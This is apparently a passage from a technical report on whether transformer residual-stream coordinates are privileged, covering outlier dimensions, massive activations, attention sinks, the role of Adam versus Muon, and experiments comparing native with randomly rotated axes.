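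A maximum of 20 does not guarantee axes that look random. In a vector with 1,600 coordinates, one value of 20 among Gaussian values of typical size 1 still gives a kurtosis of about 66. The penalty also depends on the axes. Varimax chooses axes that make the sum of fourth powers large, while this penalty makes the same kind of sum small. In the example of two sparse sources, the penalty would be lower for axes at 45 degrees to the sources than for axes that line up with them. Training with it could therefore push strong features away from the native axes rather than treat all axes alike.

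A penalty can avoid this bias. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the largest singular values of a weight matrix, which rotations do not change. This also suppressed outliers in the image encoder SigLIP-2. The authors measured these outliers inside the feed-forward layers, where the native axes already have a special role, so the result may not carry over to the residual stream.

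The same experiments suggest that changing the optimizer late is not enough to remove large outliers. SigLIP-2 was originally trained with AdamW, and large outliers remained after it was fine-tuned with Muon, as we would expect from the symmetry argument.

### Alignment without outliers

Removing outliers removes the most conspicuous difference between native and random axes. Features could still line up with the native axes more weakly. Take the earlier example of a feature whose direction has a weight of 0.2 on one coordinate, and suppose that a token's vector is the sum of 100 equally strong features of this kind, each favouring a different coordinate. In a model with 2,048 coordinates, this alignment would raise the kurtosis by only about

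2048 × 0.2⁴ / 100 ≈ 0.03

The excess kurtosis of 0.04 that Park and colleagues report therefore does not rule out enough alignment with the coordinate axes to matter for interpreting single coordinates.

Whether features are likely to align with the native axes depends on how a model avoids outliers. With Liang and colleagues' penalty or without normalization, the optimizer can still favour those axes, and a lack of extreme values is little evidence against its weaker effects. The case against alignment is stronger for Park and colleagues' full combination. Muon and the shared gain commute with rotation, and the projections separate Adam's axes from those of the residual stream, so if the implementation matches the algebra, features should align with the native axes only by chance. This prediction comes from the symmetry of the training procedure, and the low kurtosis does not test it.

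De Varda and colleagues suggest a source of alignment with the coordinates that does not depend on outliers. If a coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons, it may respond to the same things as those neurons. They leave this for future work. An optimizer that treats all axes alike would not favour weights that make neurons write mainly to single coordinates, so the explanation probably still depends on something like Adam or separate gains.

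Comparing models trained with Adam and Muon could settle much of this, but published comparisons have mostly measured other things. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with 124 and 354 million parameters trained with each optimizer. The Muon models handled corrupted text better and adapted better to new tasks. Their internal vectors also had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread information more evenly over perpendicular directions. But rotating these vectors does not change their effective rank, so this measure cannot show whether features line up with the native axes.

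There appears to be no published test of whether features align with coordinates in language models trained with Muon. Such a test would have to specify the rest of the training setup, because a model trained with Muon can still have separate gains and embeddings trained with Adam, the combination that gave an excess kurtosis of 1,575. Park and colleagues' two 1-trillion-token models would be good candidates, since they were trained on the same data and differ sharply in their outliers. One could repeat de Varda and colleagues' comparison of native and randomly rotated axes on both models. If the native axes had an advantage only in the Adam model, the training procedure would probably be the cause. An advantage in both would mean that the symmetry argument is incomplete.

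## Outlier dimensions in trained models

Most of the evidence suggests that the function of outliers is more mechanical than semantic, even though deleting them from a model that already has them can reduce its output to nonsense. Outliers change the scale of a vector or create a place for unused attention, in much the same way whatever the text is about. A language model can also learn to predict text well without any outliers.

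### From BERT to massive activations

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT and related transformers, which learn by filling in missing words. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm that has a gain and a bias (a learned constant added afterwards) for every coordinate. In BERT-base, which has 768 coordinates, coordinates 308 and 381 had extreme gains and biases in at least half of the layers. Setting these gains and biases to zero throughout the model changed only 48 of its 110 million parameters but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing two random coordinates raised it to 2.31. In a related model, RoBERTa, zeroing two outlier coordinates raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. The damaged RoBERTa filled in "dinner" for the hidden word "action" in a passage that praised the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, action and horror.

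Removing the coordinates also damaged models fine-tuned for particular tasks. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, removing both after fine-tuning lowered BERT's accuracy by 28 points. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning, scores fell by no more than 3 points on any task, so further training can make up for the loss.

Token frequency partly explains outlier dimensions. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that values at BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with how often a token occurred in text like BERT's training data, far more than values at random coordinates did. Without the outliers, BERT predicted common words too often and rare ones too seldom, and many attention heads stopped concentrating on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark the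 start and end of a text.

Token frequency does not fully explain outlier dimensions. Removing coordinate 381 did the most damage in the middle layers, where its correlation with frequency was strongest. But removing coordinate 308 did more damage in the late layers, even though its correlation was strongest in the early ones. Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in an image model, which has no vocabulary. Removing two of them lowered the model's accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5 to 84.9 percent.

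Also in 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues described "emergent" outliers in much larger GPT-style models. They were trying to store models in 8-bit numbers and had to keep the outlier coordinates at 16 bits to preserve accuracy. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues later found that outliers depend on the training conditions, not on size alone, so the word "emergent" can mislead.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described extreme values that occur on only a few tokens. It defines an activation as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-13B, such values appeared only at coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token, whatever that token was. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and often on a full stop or line break.

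In one experiment from that work, setting the massive activations to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their average over many texts did almost no harm. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) accordingly describes them as fixed but important biases. If a constant can replace a value, the model's predictions depend on the value being large, but not on it carrying information about the particular text.

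Massive activations and outlier dimensions can occur at the same coordinate. In Qwen3-235B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 on the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also unusually large on most other tokens. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a coordinate that is unusually large on most tokens a "residual sink". Such a coordinate counts as an outlier dimension in this report.

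### How one large coordinate shrinks the rest

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. The table shows this for a vector with 1,000 coordinates, where 999 have size 1 and the last one grows. In the final column, the large coordinate has also been multiplied by a gain of 0.006. Qiu and colleagues found this gain at an outlier coordinate, while most gains were close to 1.

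| Large coordinate | Root mean square | Other coordinates after division | Large coordinate after division | Large coordinate after gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.19 |

When the large coordinate is 100, the next block receives all the other coordinates at less than a third of their usual strength. The large coordinate itself almost disappears because its gain is tiny. A layer can therefore weaken or strengthen the rest of the vector by writing more or less to this one coordinate.

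Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, let g be the largest gain, and let the outlier's own gain be at most εg. The root mean square of the normalized vector is then at most

g √((1 − r²) + ε²r²)

When ε is close to zero, this limit falls towards zero as r approaches 1. In the table's third row, r² is 0.91, so the value in the middle column is √(1 − 0.91) = 0.30.

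An outlier can do this only because normalization combines all the coordinates into one number. The outlier doesn't need to represent anything in particular, and any other coordinate could do the same if the gains matched.

### Attention sinks

Massive activations use the same arithmetic for another purpose. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query with that token's key, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values using those weights.

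Suppose that none of 200 earlier tokens is relevant, and all of them score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.5 percent, and the head adds an average of their values, which is mostly noise. Now add a token that scores 8. Since a weight is proportional to e raised to the score, this token gets

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 200) ≈ 0.94

If a head puts most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A token that absorbs unused attention in this way is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token of the text.

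To serve as a sink, a token needs a key that scores high in any context. In the last row of the table, normalization has shrunk every coordinate except the large one to 3 percent of its size, including whatever distinguished this token from others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that tokens with massive activations had nearly identical directions after the early layers of Llama 2 7B. Their keys are therefore nearly constant too, and a head can learn queries that match them. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) adds that the value matrix maps this constant vector to almost zero, so the head can attend to these tokens with almost no effect.

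The first token is suited to producing a massive activation because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same matrix to it in every text, which pushes it towards a direction that an early feed-forward block greatly amplifies. In seven models, Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item first in a text, and at least 98 percent of the items produced a massive activation there. Later blocks only add to the residual stream, so the value stays there until a block near the end cancels it by adding the opposite value.

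Researchers disagree about how the amplification works. Sun and colleagues describe it as approximately squaring the input's component along one direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that their approximation holds in only a few models, and that a single coordinate of the block's input triggers the amplification once it passes a threshold. In both accounts, the trigger is a simple property of the input vector, not the topic of the text.

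### Whether models need their outliers

Qiu and colleagues argue that rescaling by outliers is essential for training, whereas Sun and colleagues conclude that models can do without massive activations and perform just as well. Both tested this by replacing normalization with DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate cannot rescale the others. The table gives Sun and colleagues' perplexities converted to loss. Losses are comparable only within one experiment.

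| Experiment | Normalization | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | RMSNorm | 6,000 | 1.96 |
| | DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.22 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | RMSNorm | 3,818 | 2.31 |
| | DynamicTanh | 153 | 2.30 |

The outliers shrank in both experiments, but only the smaller model's performance got worse. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh version diverged at every rate they tried above 0.0005, so the models they compared differed both in rescaling and in learning rate, by a factor of almost nine. Sun and colleagues trained both of their models at 0.0003. Rescaling may matter mainly at high learning rates, although the models in the two experiments also differ in size and data.

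Qiu and colleagues also capped the activations while keeping normalization. Training failed with a cap of 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. They then added a gate to attention that lets a head scale down its output without a sink. With the gate, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the harm from capping therefore seems to come from disabling attention sinks.

When Qiu and colleagues added another small gate after each normalization, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved from 1.957 to 1.951. A model can evidently rescale its vectors without large outliers if its design provides another way to do so. Despite the paper's title, its results suggest that the rescaling matters and the outliers are replaceable. The paper leaves open why rescaling helps.

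OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS helps separate the two kinds of outlier. Its attention formula includes a trainable sink, so no real token has to act as one. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in the model, but some coordinates were still unusually large on nearly all tokens. This fits the idea that massive activations mainly serve attention, while the more widespread outliers serve normalization.

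Weakening massive activations in a trained model can slightly improve its performance. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked some of the coordinates with large gains before attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53.8 to 54.3. The attention sinks weakened but remained, which suggests that they were necessary, but not at full strength.

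### Gradients as a cause

These explanations do not account for why raw values reach the thousands in trained models. Normalization limits the large coordinate in the table to about 32, and a raw value of 100 already brings it close to that limit. Raising the raw value further has little benefit in a forward pass.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. If token t puts weight aₜₛ on token s, the gradient at the value vector of s is

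aₛₛgₛ + aₛ₊₁,ₛgₛ₊₁ + …

where gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Hundreds of later tokens may each put most of their weight on the first token, so their gradients accumulate there. In several models, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens.

A large activation reduces this pressure. If a vector has a root mean square of 32, moving one of its ordinary coordinates by 0.1 changes the normalized coordinate by only about 0.003. The gradient that passes back through normalization shrinks by the same factor. This gradient halves each time the vector's length doubles, whereas the forward effect levels off.

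To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model while reducing the gradients passing back through short value vectors, which sink tokens tend to have. The sinks largely remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. Because the intervention did not directly change the forward pass, this is good evidence that gradient pressure contributes to massive activations in models of this type.

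Massive activations are usually thought to produce attention sinks. During training, however, sinks could create the pressure that enlarges the activations, and the enlarged activations could then help maintain the sinks. In a forward pass, the activations do tend to come first. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that they appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But the order of layers in a finished model doesn't show which developed first in training.

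One result fits the gradient account poorly. When Sun and colleagues trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 percent, but the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. Under that account, fewer sinks should have reduced the pressure on activations to grow. The few remaining sinks may have received very large gradients, which a count of heads would not show, but the result suggests that something else can also drive the growth.

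### Different coordinates in different training runs

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed these coordinates through training. They compared versions of Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, that differ only in the random seed. These are the three largest coordinates at the sink token:

| Training run | Largest coordinates |
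|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three runs have no outlier coordinate in common. Random choice would produce the same result, since two random sets of three out of 1,024 coordinates overlap less than 1 percent of the time. Outlier positions also vary between BERT runs. Puccetti and colleagues found outliers at coordinates 218 and 674, instead of 308 and 381, in a BERT-base trained from another seed.

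Which coordinates become outliers is settled early in a training run. In the default model, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they were the same for ten unrelated passages of text. Their share of the sink token's squared length kept growing, from 55 percent at step 16,000 to 99 percent at the end. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why these coordinates stayed large while others that were large at first collapsed.

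The three surviving outlier dimensions also jointly support attention to the sink. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered this attention by at most 0.015 on average, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

The effect on gradients also depends more on the token's total scale than on which coordinates supply it. If the gradient is inversely proportional to the token's root mean square, their product should be the same whichever coordinate is removed. In one of their own small models, McClendon and colleagues got a product of 0.94 after removing the largest coordinate and between 0.89 and 0.95 after removing other large ones. But many coordinates in that model had similar sizes, and removing the largest changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent. A fully trained Pythia model, in which three coordinates dominate, would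 be a harder test.

Weight decay eventually stops the growth. McClendon and colleagues took a small model near its peak and continued training it with and without decay, using the same data in the same order. Without decay, the median activation at the sink token kept rising. With decay, it fell by 11 percent, even at a constant learning rate, though the largest activation only levelled off. In separate runs, the peak's height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves it. Sun and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in much larger models, where switching off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

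These measurements also help explain Adam's role in producing outliers. The raw gradients that maintain the large coordinates in Pythia-410m were about a hundredth of the size needed to balance weight decay. But Adam's scaling greatly increases the effect of small, persistent gradients. After this scaling, the force on the large coordinates exceeded the decay, while the force on random coordinates stayed near zero.

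### Necessity without a concept

Massive activations show that a coordinate can be essential to a model without representing any concept. Setting that coordinate to zero severely degrades the model's output, so it has a causal role. But its value is nearly the same for a recipe, a legal contract and a request for help with a bomb, so the model can't use it to distinguish between them.

The same function can appear at different coordinates in models trained from different seeds, because neither Adam nor the gains favour any coordinate in advance. Researchers who matched coordinates by behaviour might well pair coordinate 357 in one Pythia model with coordinate 110 in another, since both carry the attention sink. A difference in indices between seeds therefore does not show that a coordinate lacks meaning. The evidence that massive activations represent nothing in the text is how little their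 values change with the input.

A list of important coordinates from one model is useless for another model trained separately, even with the same architecture and data. McClendon and colleagues also warn that suppressing individual coordinates may fail because the sink will re-form on others. Their seed comparison does not establish this, because it compares separate training runs and not one model before and after suppression. When they zeroed the weights that write to the largest coordinate and resumed training, that same coordinate grew back.

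If zeroing a coordinate stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests, safety researchers should also try setting the coordinate to its average over ordinary text as a control. If refusal returns, the model relied on a large constant value in that coordinate, which carried no signal about harm.

Large constants can also distort methods that look for meaning beyond individual coordinates. Sparse autoencoders learn by reconstructing activations, so they have to devote features to the largest components. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained independently on the same model used different features to reconstruct the same dominant component, and that these features could then top the rankings of feature importance.

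### Outliers that predict task labels

Evidence also suggests that some outliers carry information. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks. For each fine-tuned model, they then classified sentences using only whether the highest-variance coordinate was above or below a threshold.

| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one coordinate |
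|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

GPT-2's performance barely dropped, and its three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning. On a question-answering task, one coordinate of Pythia-410m performed as well as the whole model. These coordinates clearly vary with the input, so not every outlier is a constant.

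But fine-tuning trains a model to separate two classes, and a single coordinate can reflect that separation without having a special role. Suppose the classes end up at 10 and −10 along some direction, and every coordinate also has random scatter with a standard deviation of 1. A coordinate with a weight of only 0.2 on this direction has class averages of 2 and −2, so a threshold at zero classifies about 98 percent of sentences correctly. Its variance is 1 + 2² = 5, compared with 1 for a coordinate with no weight on the direction. A larger weight therefore raises both variance and accuracy, and Rudman and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier did almost as well as the full model on the question-answering task, although the largest did much worse.

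The experiment also can't show that the outliers encoded this knowledge before fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning across their four random seeds, so the persistence of the same outliers doesn't mean that they would recur in a model pre-trained from scratch. BERT can still learn the same kinds of task after losing its two outliers, which suggests that their contribution is replaceable. A reasonable interpretation is that fine-tuning encoded the class difference partly in coordinates that were already large. Showing that the native axes matter would require running the same threshold test on randomly rotated axes.

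The clearest case of an outlier with a describable function comes from the last layer, where the coordinates feed directly into the scores for the next token. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outliers there, which are extreme on most inputs, raise the scores of frequent words. The other coordinates can outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. This fits Puccetti and colleagues' link between outliers and word frequency. These outliers provide a default guess that favours common words, but they do not represent what a particular text says.

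## Comparing a model's own axes with rotated ones

Outliers occupy only a few of a model's coordinates. To find out whether the rest also differ from arbitrary axes, a researcher can test whether single native coordinates track something outside the model, such as another model or a list of word ratings, better than single rotated coordinates do. De Varda and colleagues did this for 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three are Mamba models, which replace attention with a running state that they update token by token.

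### The matching score

In the simplest case, the outside target is another language model. Both models read the same 627 sentences, and the researchers average each model's residual stream over the tokens of each sentence, which gives every coordinate one value per sentence. For each coordinate of the target, they use 60 percent of the sentences to find the source model's most strongly correlated coordinate, whether the correlation is positive or negative. They then measure that pair's correlation on another 20 percent and average the results over all the target's coordinates. Because the second step uses new sentences, a pair that matched only by luck will score about zero on average.

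Next they rotate the source model's axes and repeat the whole procedure. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, each by its own angle, so multiplying every angle by α applies a fraction α of the rotation. For the 53-degree turn in the two-coordinate example, α = 0.5 means a turn of about 27 degrees. At α = 0 the axes are the native ones, and at α = 1 they are fully random. Rotation leaves the distances between sentences unchanged, so if the score falls as α grows, the native axes contribute something beyond those distances.

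De Varda and colleagues also use gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score, and they treat that score as a ceiling. The search starts from the model's own axes and may not find the best rotation, so the true ceiling could be higher.

The score allows several target coordinates to share one partner. *Soft Matching Distance* criticizes such matching for making wide networks look similar to everything. It gives an example in which two small networks have nothing in common, yet each matches a third network perfectly because the third is twice as large and contains copies of both. Rotation leaves the number of axes the same, so this does not bias the comparison between native and rotated axes, but it makes scores for models of different widths hard to compare.

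### Other models and human brains

The researchers compared Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, and it was higher on the native axes in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs, so the advantage of the native axes does not depend on a shared architecture.

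The rotated score is close to the native one because models that represent sentences in similar ways are also similar along many random mixtures of coordinates. If sentences differ mainly along a few directions, almost any axis will reflect some of those differences.

To compare the models with brains, de Varda and colleagues used fMRI recordings of people reading the same 627 sentences, which came from two experiments. They compared the models with voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, in regions that respond to language. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, losses of 17 and 27 percent. Alignment fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

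These correlations are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the selected voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. Each voxel also pools the activity of a very large number of neurons, so the match is not between single coordinates and single neurons.

The result depends somewhat on how the matching treats signs. When the researchers accepted only positive correlations, the native coordinates' advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal. They trace this to the largest GPT-2 model, where all coordinates in the late layers share a component with the same sign. With positive-only matching, native coordinates cannot match voxels that respond in the opposite way, while rotated ones can. Since a coordinate's sign is arbitrary, accepting both signs seems the better choice.

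### Linguistic features

Recurring axes don't necessarily stand for anything people can name, so de Varda and colleagues also used labelled linguistic features as targets. Three of the five feature sets pair an acceptable example with an unacceptable one. They cover the endings of invented words, 12 kinds of grammatical construction, and category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems"). For the other two, people rated 13,372 words on how strongly they experience each word's meaning through each of six senses, and on how pleasant, arousing and controllable they find it.

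| Feature set | Native score minus rotated score | Models favouring native axes | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The average advantage was positive at all four depths tested and for each of the 12 grammatical constructions, but it was statistically clear for only eight of the constructions.

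The best rotation scored far above the native axes on every feature set. For a yes-or-no label, the score depends on a single axis, so the search only has to turn one axis to the direction that best predicts the label, much like training a linear classifier on all the coordinates. The best rotation's high score therefore confirms that models hold information about the label in combinations of coordinates, and that no single native coordinate captures nearly as much of it.

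Each feature set gets its own rotation, while the native axes are the same for all of them, which could make the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore fitted one rotation to all the features together, and its scores differed from those of the separate rotations by at most 0.015. This resolves the concern, but the test was fairly easy, since the feature sets contain 23 labels and ratings in total and even the smallest models have 768 axes to assign to them.

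The ceiling was also far above the native score for the other language models, but the gap was smaller in the brain data. With all the language voxels included, the native axes scored 0.044 in the first experiment, compared with 0.037 for random axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The native axes were therefore about a third of the way from random to best, and the second experiment gave a similar result. This is why the paper's title includes the phrase "partially canonical".

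### Keeping the outliers out

De Varda and colleagues left the first token out of each sentence's average, as well as the last if it was punctuation or a special token. These tokens had far larger vectors than the others in most of the models, and including them inflated the results.

For example, suppose one coordinate has a massive activation of 3,000 on the first token of every text. This adds 300 to the coordinate's average over a 10-token sentence and 150 over a 20-token sentence, so the average would track sentence length. So would the average of the corresponding coordinate in any other model with a massive activation, and the two would match very well without representing anything about the sentences beyond their length.

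Dropping these tokens removes most massive activations but not outlier dimensions, which are large on ordinary tokens too. An outlier dimension that also varies a lot could create a gap by spoiling the rotated axes. Take 1,000 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 60 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. After a random rotation, the outlier contributes about 60/√1000 ≈ 1.9 to the standard deviation of each new axis, and all the other coordinates together contribute about 1. Any signal that those others carry now has to compete with the outlier's variation on every axis, which cuts its correlations to about

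1 / √(1.9² + 1²) ≈ 0.47

of what they would otherwise be. The native axes would then beat the rotated ones even if 999 of them were arbitrary.

Giving every coordinate the same variance before rotating would prevent this. De Varda and colleagues standardize each coordinate, but their description doesn't specify whether they do so before rotating or only after. Checking their published code should resolve this. Until then, the gap is good evidence that the basis as a whole is special, but weaker evidence that ordinary coordinates are.

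### Sparser readouts and slow growth

If features tend to align with the native axes, a classifier that predicts a feature should need fewer coordinates on those axes than on rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues trained linear classifiers and regressions on all the coordinates, then computed the kurtosis of the resulting weights. High kurtosis means that the weight is concentrated on a few coordinates. In every model they tested, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than on rotated ones.

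The researchers suggest that concentrating features in a few coordinates could reduce interference between them, but they did not test this. They also fitted the classifiers from outside the model, so even if a classifier can read a feature from a few coordinates, the model's own layers may not read it the same way.

The advantage of the native axes comes mostly from training. The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 29 points in training. The average gap between native and rotated scores was 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000, and the gap was still growing at the last checkpoint.

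As the gap widened, the overall score peaked between about steps 500 and 2,000 in all but the smallest model size, then dropped and only partly recovered. The models were therefore not becoming more alike in every respect.

The timing of the late growth does not rule out outliers as its cause. The positions of the massive activations in Pythia-410m had settled by about step 4,000, but the activations kept growing until the end of training.

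### What a small, consistent gap means

There is strong statistical evidence that native and rotated axes differ. When all 12 models favour the native axes, the test that de Varda and colleagues use gives a p-value of 2/2¹², or about 0.0005, the lowest possible for 12 models. The p-value depends on how consistently the models agree, so it would be the same if every gap were a hundred times smaller. The models are also less independent than the test assumes, because four are different sizes of GPT-2 and every comparison between models involves Pythia-160M.

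The differences are small in practice. Suppose the best rotated axis has a correlation of 0.20 with a yes-or-no label, and a native coordinate's correlation is 0.018 higher, the gain the researchers found for grammar. If values within each class are Gaussian and the classes are equally common, a threshold on the rotated axis classifies 58.1 percent of cases correctly, and a threshold on the native coordinate 58.8 percent. A direction with a correlation of 0.78, the ceiling for grammar, would reach 89 percent. Fitting a direction is therefore a better way to monitor a model for a known feature than looking for a coordinate.

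The published averages also don't show how the advantage is distributed across coordinates. The difference of 0.02 between models could mean that every coordinate matches slightly better than a random axis would, or that 5 percent of coordinates gain 0.4 and the rest gain nothing. Intervening on a few selected coordinates would have a real basis in the second case but hardly any in the first.

De Varda and colleagues did not test any safety features, such as refusal, harmfulness or deception. The gains varied threefold between the features they did test, so there is no good way to extrapolate to safety. The closest feature was probably the emotional ratings, where three of the 12 models showed no advantage for the native axes. But a list of unpleasant words is very different from a set of harmful requests. The same method would work with requests labelled harmful or harmless, as long as the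 two groups did not also differ in length or style.

The study also only reads coordinates and never changes them, so it cannot support a causal claim.

### Vision and hearing

The method of comparing native and rotated axes comes from research on the senses. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across people, across artificial networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. The full study, which covers vision and hearing, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. De Varda and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, report that native axes in the visual system and in image-recognition networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do.

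De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may be responsible, because one vector has to carry information about word forms, grammar, meaning and discourse. A simpler possible explanation is that image-recognition networks normally apply an activation function to each unit separately, while the coordinates of a residual stream don't pass through one. The comparison changes the architecture as well as the subject matter. It would be fairer to compare the image networks with neurons inside the feed-forward layers of language models.

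In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation functions make some axes more useful than others. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for differing from them. Those that matched were more accurate, whichever layer the researchers chose, and the difference was larger for deeper layers.

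This comparison does not isolate the effect of the axes, because the measure of alignment also depends on overall geometry. A network rewarded for matching a trained reference can gain useful information from it, and one rewarded for differing may lose some. A good control would reward a third group for matching a rotated copy of the reference, which has the same geometry on different axes. If that group did as well as the one matching the original, the axes would not explain the benefit.

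### Rotating finished models

Engineers were routinely discarding models' native axes while psychologists and neuroscientists were measuring the advantage of those axes. Because of the residual stream's symmetry, engineers can rotate it in a trained model and adjust the weights to match, which changes the model's predictions only by rounding error.

QuaRot rotates a model's axes to make the model easier to store in four-bit numbers. Suppose a token's vector has 1,024 coordinates, one of which equals 60 while the others have a typical size of 1. If each coordinate is rounded to a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, the step has to be 60/7 ≈ 8.6 to cover the largest value, and nearly all the other coordinates round to zero. QuaRot uses rotation matrices whose entries all have the same size, here 1/√1024 = 1/32, so the value of 60 adds or subtracts only 60/32 ≈ 1.9 in each new coordinate. The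 largest coordinate falls to around 5 and the step to around 0.7, so rounding preserves most of the information.

SpinQuant, which Zechun Liu and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random. Different random rotations give the same model output when the arithmetic is exact, but Liu and colleagues found that after rounding, accuracy on reasoning tasks could differ by up to 13 percentage points between them.

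SliceGPT uses the symmetry for nearly the opposite purpose. It rotates the axes towards the directions in which the activations vary most, which concentrates the variation in some coordinates, and then deletes the coordinates that vary least. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the parameters of some large models this way with little loss of accuracy.

The term "privileged basis" has more than one meaning. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers which transformations of a network's internal vectors leave its accuracy unchanged. One example is a rotation that the next layer undoes, which the paper notes casts doubt on a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues, in their work on toy models, instead call a basis privileged if there is an incentive for features to line up with it, and add that features often do not. Rotating a trained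 model cannot show whether such an incentive existed during training, and it does not remove the statistical difference between the axes used in training and randomly chosen ones.

If someone rotated Pythia-160M at random and adjusted its weights to compensate, the copy would predict the same text as the original. In the test of de Varda and colleagues, however, the copy's coordinates would score about 0.25 against other models instead of 0.27. Every random rotation in their experiment corresponds to a working model like this, so the trained model does not need its extra alignment with other models to function. The alignment results from how training went. It could matter again if someone continued training the copy with Adam, since Adam's updates depend on the axes.

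QuaRot and SpinQuant also rotate the value vectors inside each attention head and absorb that rotation into the neighbouring weights. They cannot do the same to the inputs to the feed-forward blocks' activation functions, because those functions would give different results after a rotation.

### Special directions that are not coordinates

A direction can have a distinctive function without lying near any coordinate axis. The clearest candidates are in the model's last matrix, often called the unembedding, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The more the final vector points along a token's direction, the higher that token scores.

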